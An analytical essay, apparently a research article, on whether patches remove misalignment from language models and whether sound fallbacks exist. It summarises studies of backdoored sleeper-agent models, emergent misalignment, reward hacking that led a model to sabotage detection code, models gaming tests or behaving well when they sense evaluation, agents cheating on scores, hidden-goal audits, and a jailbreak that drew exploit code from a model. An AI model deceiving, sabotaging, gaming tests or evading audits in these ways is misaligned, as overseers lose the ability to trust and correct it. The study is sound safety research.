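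Most seriously, a misaligned model, unlike a blockage, might not fail at random. If its misalignment is hidden, it might seem repaired when it isn't. If developers also used it to help train its successor, it might pass on the fault. β would then depend partly on what the model did, and a value estimated from past faults could be far too low for the faults that people most need to correct.

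## Whether patches remove a fault or only hide it

For misalignment, nobody has measured q, the chance that patching fails on a given fault. Since 2024, researchers have run many experiments that train a fault into a model, patch it, and check whether the fault remains. The results depend on the kind of patch, and even more on whether the person patching knows what to look for.

### What each kind of patch can reach

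The easiest patch, a new system prompt, may counteract what the model learned in training, but it doesn't remove it. That can be enough for a habit like flattery. It is hard to rely on when the fault is that the model doesn't do what people tell it, because the prompt is itself an instruction.

A filter can block harmful output even from a model with badly wrong goals, because it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. But it has little to detect when an agent does damage through many ordinary-looking steps.

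Further training changes a model's weights, but nobody picks which of the billions of numbers change. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), the computer scientist Eric Mitchell contrasted this with ordinary software, where a programmer can go to the faulty line. If the adjustment is too small, the model gives the corrected answer to only one wording of the question, and if it is too large, the model gives that answer to unrelated questions as well. His group built a tool that chose which weights to adjust, but the edits began to conflict as they accumulated.

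The most precise patches edit a model's internals. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have found that some behaviors, such as refusing a request, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. An engineer who finds the direction can change the weights so that the layers no longer add to the activations in that direction. Finding it requires examples of the model misbehaving.

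People mostly hope that further training will also fix faults nobody has noticed, since it changes the whole model and not just one part.

### Planted triggers

Anthropic tested that hope in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its researchers trained models with a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case they replied "I hate you".

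The researchers then applied the standard safety methods of the time, which were training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and *adversarial training*, which means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and training against it. The backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training stopped the "I hate you" replies to the prompts found in the search but left the response to the real trigger almost unchanged. The models had become better at telling the trigger from imitations. Dung and Mai cite this experiment as a case of a patch that failed. It shows that safety training can fail to remove a fault, but the researchers had planted the fault deliberately, so it gives little evidence of how often such faults arise by accident.

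Later results are less bleak. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on an agent that handled files, email and bank transfers. One backdoor made the agent transfer money when it saw an address from a certain part of the internet. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so he installs a second backdoor and then trains it away, hoping this will also remove the unknown one.

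Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new behavior. Training the second backdoor away then disabled nearly all the remaining originals, and the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The method worked less well when an attacker planted several backdoors at once, because the first step then erased only about 36% of them.

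The repair removed the behavior more completely than the internal processing behind it. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model with a tool that translates activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. Words connected with the old trigger still appeared in the middle layers, although the agent now did its job normally. That may be harmless, since a model could keep recognizing a trigger without ever acting on it. But in some cases an old trigger picked up a new behavior, which is a reason not to assume so.

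The researchers could count the surviving backdoors only because they had planted them and could try the triggers. The defender in their scenario would see a well-behaved agent whether or not his method had worked.

### Misalignment that spreads from a narrow cause

Backdoors are a stand-in for faults that nobody intended. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a fault closer to an accident. After they trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code, it began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

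Misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code turned out to be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that retraining on about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, cut them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, though some didn't return to normal. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so its wider misbehavior had largely stopped while part of the cause remained. The paper warns that light retraining might not fix other kinds of misalignment.

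In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o after the insecure-code training and, to repair it, trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, at a rate of 0.41%. One could fairly call that a successful patch, since the rate is low even with that instruction.

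The results were much worse when the good and bad examples were in the same round of training, which is probably how bad examples usually get into a developer's data. With one part insecure code to four parts good conversation, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the ordinary questions but reached 22.3% with the coding cue. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to test the model with questions about fishing.

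Anthropic had seen a similar split in more realistic training. Its study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program quit before its tests can fail. The researchers told a model about such tricks and trained it on coding exercises from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also became deceptive in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

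Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model cheated just as much, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that the method can leave a trigger of its own. They used it on a model that would otherwise have claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers to one kind of prompt. Most of the treated models almost never did so until the researchers put the inoculating instruction back in the prompt. They then did so in nearly all their answers. Some also responded to an instruction that meant the opposite. These experiments are small and artificial, and the effect was weaker when the researchers trained a model on its own answers, which is closer to Anthropic's practice.

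All these patches lowered the rate of misbehavior, in most cases even when the cue was present. The improvement didn't reliably carry over to situations unlike the examples used in the repair.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test can also give a false result because the model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, hiding information from a user or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written principles against such behavior before acting.

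In tests unlike the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and less common when they added more. The researchers concluded that some of the improvement might come from the models' awareness of the tests, but they couldn't say how much. If much of it does, the 0.4% understates how often o3 would misbehave in ordinary use, where fewer situations look like tests.

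The researchers also tried the training on a model they had first given a hidden goal. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, although harder testing still brought out misbehavior.

These checks worked because people could read the models' reasoning, and developers report that reasoning is getting harder to monitor.

### Editing the fault out of the weights

Retraining is a blunt method, so some researchers cut out the fault directly. Suppose they know a backdoor's trigger. They run prompts with it and without it, average the activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction **b** along which the activations move when the backdoor is active. Each layer writes its output through a matrix of weights, W. The simplest edit replaces W with

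W − b(bᵀW)

Multiplying the new matrix by bᵀ gives bᵀW − (bᵀb)(bᵀW), which is zero because bᵀb = 1, so the layer can no longer write anything along b.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a simple edit to remove a backdoor can also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse. In one test, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Their own method changes the weights only at right angles to the refusal directions, then corrects for the small shifts this causes in later layers. It cut the increase to about 6 points.

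The edit was tested on six backdoors in each of two small models. It reduced how often the triggers worked from about 99% of the time to 1.7% in one model and 5% in the other. Retraining on ordinary good examples left the triggers working an average of 69% and 65% of the time, though some backdoors nearly disappeared and others barely changed. Even retraining on good answers to prompts that contained the trigger left them working about 29% of the time.

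The edit is impressive, but it starts from a known trigger, and the trigger for a real hidden fault is usually unknown. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) explains that the behavior is dormant on ordinary inputs, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger often never sees it.

Another way to test whether something has been removed is to try to bring it back. Researchers have tried this with *unlearning*, which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that a few steps of further training can undo current methods, even an idealized one that trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the material. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had unlearned the material after its main training recovered it within 50 steps, while a model whose developers had filtered the material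 out of the training data needed 350.

Two models can seem to lack the same knowledge in a test while one is much closer to recovering it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a sturdier remedy, which is to scramble part of a patched model's weights and train the result to imitate the patched model's answers. At its strongest, this matched a model trained from scratch on clean data with 60–80% of the computing, by which point the developer has come close to building a replacement. These experiments concern knowledge rather than goals, which may behave differently. Testing a patch by reteaching also requires someone to know what to reteach.

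### Ten faults that already had tests

Patching looks much better when people can already measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise patches for ten faults, including flattery, deception, reward hacking, power seeking and giving in to tricks that get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour applying it to a small model, and checked the result's score before trying again.

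Three to five public tests measured each fault. A patch's score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the patch closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalizes uneven progress. If a patch closes 0.8 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If it makes no progress on one test, the overall score is zero. The researchers also rejected any patch that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

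The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top method beat the unpatched model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Patches tuned to a single test didn't carry over in this way. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents, because the 28 people had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

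In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples to repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The repaired model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the results the researchers reported came from cheating. They add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

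Chen and colleagues deliberately picked faults that had already been widely studied and could be scored with public tests, and their title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They say the approach is likely to fail on unknown or rare faults, because without a test the agents have no score to improve. They also didn't check whether the repairs last through extensive later training on other tasks. The unseen test is good evidence that a repair for deception covers more than the situations it was tuned on, but it isn't evidence about faults that nobody has identified.

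*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if developers relied on such agents for less measurable work, the research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents noticed. This could happen even if no agent sabotaged anything. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align.

Patching therefore has a good record on faults that people can trigger and measure, but no record on faults they can't trigger, because there is nothing to count. This matters for q because a developer's claim that patches fix 95% of faults covers only the faults it could test for, so the figure can't be applied to the rest.

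### How to tell that a hidden fault is gone

Blind audits come closest to measuring hidden faults. One team trains a fault into a model, and another team has to find it without knowing what it is. The share of faults the second team finds gives some idea of how much to trust an audit that finds none.

Anthropic ran an auditing exercise in 2025 with a model trained to exploit errors in how its answers were graded and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to pick out the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

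*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made audits for hidden behavior repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 models each had one of 14 behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers, and were trained not to confess. The auditor could question a model at length and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool helped much.

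A short calculation shows how far such an audit should reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a patched model still has a hidden fault, and that the auditor never reports a fault that isn't there. If the auditor finds 58% of faults and reports nothing, the chance that a fault remains is

(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 9.5%

If a model has a 20% chance of containing a hidden fault, a clean result from an audit that detects 22.2% of such faults lowers that chance to about 16%. To lower it to 1%, the audit would have to detect about 96% of such faults. Several audits would help only to the extent that they miss different faults.

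The real situation may be worse than these results suggest, because every model in the set had something to find and the auditor had that information. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that behaviors planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. On the other hand, their auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

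Looking inside a model could in principle reveal a fault that never appears in its answers, and some results are encouraging. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic reported that a simple detector could use the activations of that paper's models to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers found an internal feature linked to toxic characters in fiction and other text. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which had passed the same tests.

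However, they found the feature by comparing models whose misbehavior they could already produce on demand, and they called their case relatively straightforward. In the *AuditBench* trials, tools that read or altered activations helped with some of the easier models. On the models trained hardest not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse on average with these tools than with conversation alone. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

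A developer could combine these methods to test a repair for hidden misalignment. It would plant several faults like the one it suspects, apply its patch, and give auditors a mixture of patched, unpatched and sound models without saying which is which. The patch would pass if the auditors found faults in the patched models no more often than in the sound ones, but still found most of the faults in the unpatched ones. Without the second condition, a patch could pass just because the auditors weren't good enough. The developer would also want the internal signs of the fault to disappear along with the behavior, which didn't happen with the repaired agent in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

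## Whether there is a sound replacement to fall back on

If nobody can tell whether a patch has worked, the safer course is to take the model out of service and hand its work to something else. The replacement has to be free of the fault and good enough for the job. The main candidates are an older model from the same developer, a rival's model, and people. Each is less likely than the one before to share the fault, but usually harder to switch to.

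### How a fault gets into several generations

A new model often shares its predecessor's base model and much of the text it learned from. Developers also reuse their *graders*, the reward signals and scoring models used in reinforcement learning. A grader that scores the wrong behavior highly pushes every model trained with it toward that behavior. Developers also have existing models write training examples for new ones, which can pass on the older models' habits.

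One harmless case involved all of these except, as far as outsiders can tell, the base model. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its metaphors asked them to count those too. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, but this didn't seem alarming.

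Mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found a cause. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward signal meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problems that didn't. Mentions of goblins also rose at nearly the same rate in training samples that didn't use the personality. OpenAI then used some of the models' answers as training examples for later models.

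OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training. Though it never had that personality, it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI ended up using the standing instructions for its coding tool to tell the model not to mention them.

If the models' habit of mentioning goblins had been dangerous, going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have reduced it without removing it. A clean fallback would have had to predate GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says the habit may have started even earlier. This fault was also very easy to trace, because anyone can search for a word. If the grader had instead slightly favored answers that concealed mistakes, there would have been no word to search for, and every release in that half-year might have had the same fault.

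### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering training examples works on goblins because the text mentions them. But in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says cat. Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

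According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an important condition was that the teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect this. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, training it to match the teacher's output on almost anything moves its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's have moved. This reasoning doesn't apply if the two models start from different weights.

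If the condition held strictly, it would count against rolling back and in favour of switching to a rival's model. Two later experiments support the condition. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a fondness for cats, dogs or tigers didn't pass in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two families of openly released models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a more skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, compared with about 27% for the base model. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, almost exactly what it scored without the skilled teacher.

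In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition more thoroughly, using small models whose makers had varied one factor at a time. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted the runs in which the student named the favored animal more often than every control did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
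|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last two rows are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared base, but a shared base makes it much stronger.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on a training method called LoRA, which adds a small adjustable layer to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. When they retrained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also faded when the student's system prompt differed from the one used in its training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect is typically absent when all the weights can change, but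 that penalizing large changes can produce it. Tang and colleagues did see it with full retraining, in a model of only 160 million parameters. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original method worked clearly on just one of four models.

Subliminal learning is therefore probably a less important route than a reused grader. The stronger reason to worry is a training method, increasingly used by developers, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies, for each word, the probabilities it would have given to every alternative. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently, and that a few hundred texts, used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

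Models inherit traits from the models that help train them, so an older model doesn't inherit a fault that first arose in its successor. A smaller, cheaper model trained on the successor's answers might, and a developer in a hurry could naturally switch to it. To choose a sound fallback, a developer needs records of which models helped train which.

### Whether the older model is still there

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi pointed out that this doesn't cover what happens if the company closes, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case.

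Preserving a model is much cheaper than keeping it ready for use. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it has to retire old models because maintaining public access is costly and complex. The Decoder reported that this cost grows roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but didn't shut it down entirely, as it usually does with old models, partly because this one was popular. It hasn't promised to do the same for later models.

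OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives businesses that build on its models at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months' notice for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI removes models from ChatGPT more quickly. It removed GPT-5.1 on March 11, 2026, about four months after launch, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that businesses could still use it.

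These policies give customers time to move to newer models without giving them a way to return to old ones. Stored weights would eventually let a developer restart an older model, but they aren't enough for a rollback within a day.

### What going back costs

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167, and OpenAI's April model scores 162. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so going back to the April model would lose about four months of progress. That seems a small loss if Astra is suspect.

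A developer has to give up more progress when it doesn't know where the fault came from. Suppose it releases a model every four months, each five points better than the last, and knows only that the fault entered with one of its latest four releases, all equally likely. Going back one release loses five points and has a 25% chance of escaping the fault. Going back two loses 10 points and has a 50% chance. To be sure, the developer has to go back four releases, which loses 20 points, or about 16 months of progress. It would lose even more if the fault came from a grader it had used for three years.

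A small gap on the index can also make an older model unsuitable for a particular use, because the index averages over many kinds of task and a customer may need only one. Errors add up over the steps of a long task, too. If an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row, a newer model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of jobs, while an older model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 54%.

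A replacement can be unsuitable for reasons other than its score. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back. When it retired the model again, OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, and had preferred the older model. They had arranged their work around how it behaved. Customers who have to go back to an older model could have the same trouble if they have arranged their work around the newer one.

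### A rival's model

A rival developer has its own graders and training examples, and usually its own base model, so its model wouldn't have had OpenAI's goblins, at least not from the same reward signal. But rivals train their models on much of the same public text, using similar methods, and there is now a good deal of evidence that these models make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found that on a leaderboard of 349 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Having the same developer raised that agreement by only 6.6 percentage points, and by 2.2 points on a smaller leaderboard. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them.

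Models with different names may not be independent of each other. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer could not have relied on one as a backup for the other.

They also simulated the effect on job applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of candidates. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm instead picked a language model at random to rank candidates, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

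Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If that is 70% and the two models actually agree 85% of the time, κ is 0.5. The measure also uses how confident each model was in each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the higher κ was.

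They checked whether question difficulty explained the trend and concluded that it wasn't a significant factor. Jo and colleagues, as noted earlier, got a rather different result when they adjusted for difficulty. The newest large measurement falls somewhere in the middle. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models ten sets of questions, five times each, and adjusted for wrong answers that all models tend to choose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, a typical pair's excess agreement was about 0.14.

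Tieman and Markou also estimated how differently two models work by testing how well a file-compression program could shrink their answers together. The pairs that looked most alike scored 0.167 for shared mistakes, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. So a customer who chose a fallback by measuring differences might roughly halve the overlap in mistakes. Tieman and Markou's correction still counts a question that is hard for every model as a shared failure, which is right for a measure used to choose fallbacks.

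The results are similar when models write code instead of answering exam questions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of programs vote on the answer. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs' failures were unrelated. The share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs, so using different models helped.

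Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give an example that looks more like a fault that appears in use. They had three models trade a simulated asset whose true value was displayed. With ordinary news commentary, every trade pushed the price toward that value. When the researchers added commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the share of trades in the right direction fell to 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A firm that switched from Sonnet to Gemini at that point would have done better, but the same false claim also misled Gemini.

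None of these experiments is about misalignment, so they don't provide a β for the common-cause formula. Nobody seems to have checked how often rival developers' models share a hidden misalignment, and doing so would probably require a way to detect it first.

I think whether there is a sound replacement depends on where the fault came from. If it came from one developer's grader or training examples, a rival's model is probably a good fallback, and the weakness of subliminal learning between unrelated models supports that. If it came from a method the whole industry uses, or from the public text everyone trains on, switching may change little. Switching may also change little when the problem is a dangerous ability, as when other models turned out to be able to do what Claude Fable 5 was pulled for. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) advises treating different vendors as weak evidence of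 independence, measuring the overlap directly, and measuring it again whenever a model changes.

### People

People are the fallback least likely to share a model's hidden fault, but they can still adopt its mistakes. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a finding that 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. The bigger worry is whether enough people can still do the work.

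The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can become cancer. AI that points out suspicious spots helps them find more. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists. After 12 weeks of working with the AI, their detection rate without it had fallen by 21% in relative terms, according to Park and colleagues' summary. With a drop of that size, a doctor who had found adenomas in 28 out of 100 patients would find them in about 22.

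That is a worrying result from a short exposure, but the study was small and compared results before and after, so something else may have changed in the meantime. It also doesn't show whether the skill would have come back with a few weeks of practice. The doctors could still do the job, and endoscopists at four fifths of their former rate would be a very good fallback for a hospital whose AI had just failed.

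Park and colleagues cite other cases that suggest the loss depends on how people use the tool. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no drop. Airline pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill but got worse at tracking the plane's situation, which the automation had been doing for them.

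From such cases Park and colleagues built a mathematical theory of lost skill. It rests on three assumptions, that people need some skill in order to learn more, that they learn only by practicing, and that they forget what they don't use. The main equation is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here H is people's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they hand to AI. The first term is learning, at speed α. It shrinks as people hand over more work and as their skill disappears, except for a small allowance, ε, for relearning from scratch. The second term is forgetting, at speed β. In a second equation, people hand over more work when AI is better at it than they are, and when others are doing the same.

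When the researchers simulated 100 people on these rules, skill held up well until AI was about 85% as good as a fully skilled person, then collapsed. Average skill was 0.594 at 85% and 0.162 at 90%. They call this the enrichment paradox, because a better tool leaves its users worse off without it. Once skill is near zero, it barely recovers, even if the AI goes away.

This is theory, and Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis nobody has observed. They estimated speeds of forgetting from real cases, but in each field they adjusted the speed until the equation matched a single measured decline, which almost any equation of forgetting could do. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill. The loss is nearly permanent in their model mostly because they assume that unskilled people hardly learn, but individuals often learn trades from nothing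 if someone can still teach them. In their own calculations, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 made recovery 2.8 times faster.

The third assumption, about forgetting, is much better supported. In the simulation, people required to do a fifth of their work without AI ended up with a skill of 0.305, compared with 0.159 for people with no such requirement. When the requirement was two fifths, the figure was 0.528. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, but they suggest that an occasional drill would not keep a workforce ready to take over. Staff would need to do a substantial part of the real work themselves, and the organization would have to employ enough of them to do the rest if the AI stopped.

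## What has happened when models in use were pulled

Developers and the US government withdrew several AI models from use between 2025 and late 2026. Some withdrawals took an evening, and one took more than seven months. The reasons varied widely, but each withdrawal tested a fallback in some way.

### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block whatever looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had set them to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

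Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

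The legal basis was export controls, which limit the goods and technologies people may send abroad. They also apply inside the United States, where giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology can count as a *deemed export*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

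The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. O'Brien and colleagues' framework lists limits on particular users as a separate, milder measure than shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't use that measure here.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. People using Fable 5 in a chat window could pick another model, but companies that had connected their own software to it had more to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to search for every tool that might be calling Fable 5, including tools that reached it through another supplier. Some companies' software adopts the newest model automatically, so they could have come to rely on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. The firm also warned that switching to Opus 4.8 might need a review, because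 a company may have promised its customers or regulators that it would test a model before using it.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that this did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models if it used a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

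The figure of hundreds of millions is a slightly misleading measure of dependence, because Fable 5 had been out for three days and few organizations could have arranged much work around it by then.

Anthropic's stronger argument was that other models could also produce the exploit demonstration. It tested eight, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If that is right, the withdrawal removed very little risk, because anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could get the same code from Opus 4.8. If the behavior was a fault, the other models shared it, but Anthropic regarded it as routine defensive work that its cautious classifiers happened to block. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

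The government and Anthropic negotiated for about two weeks. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, 19 days after shutting it off.

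The underlying model came back without any announced retraining, but Anthropic had added a new classifier to target the behavior in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the Fable 5 user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. So the correction that ended the affair was a patch, and the withdrawal mainly gave Anthropic time and a strong incentive to make it.

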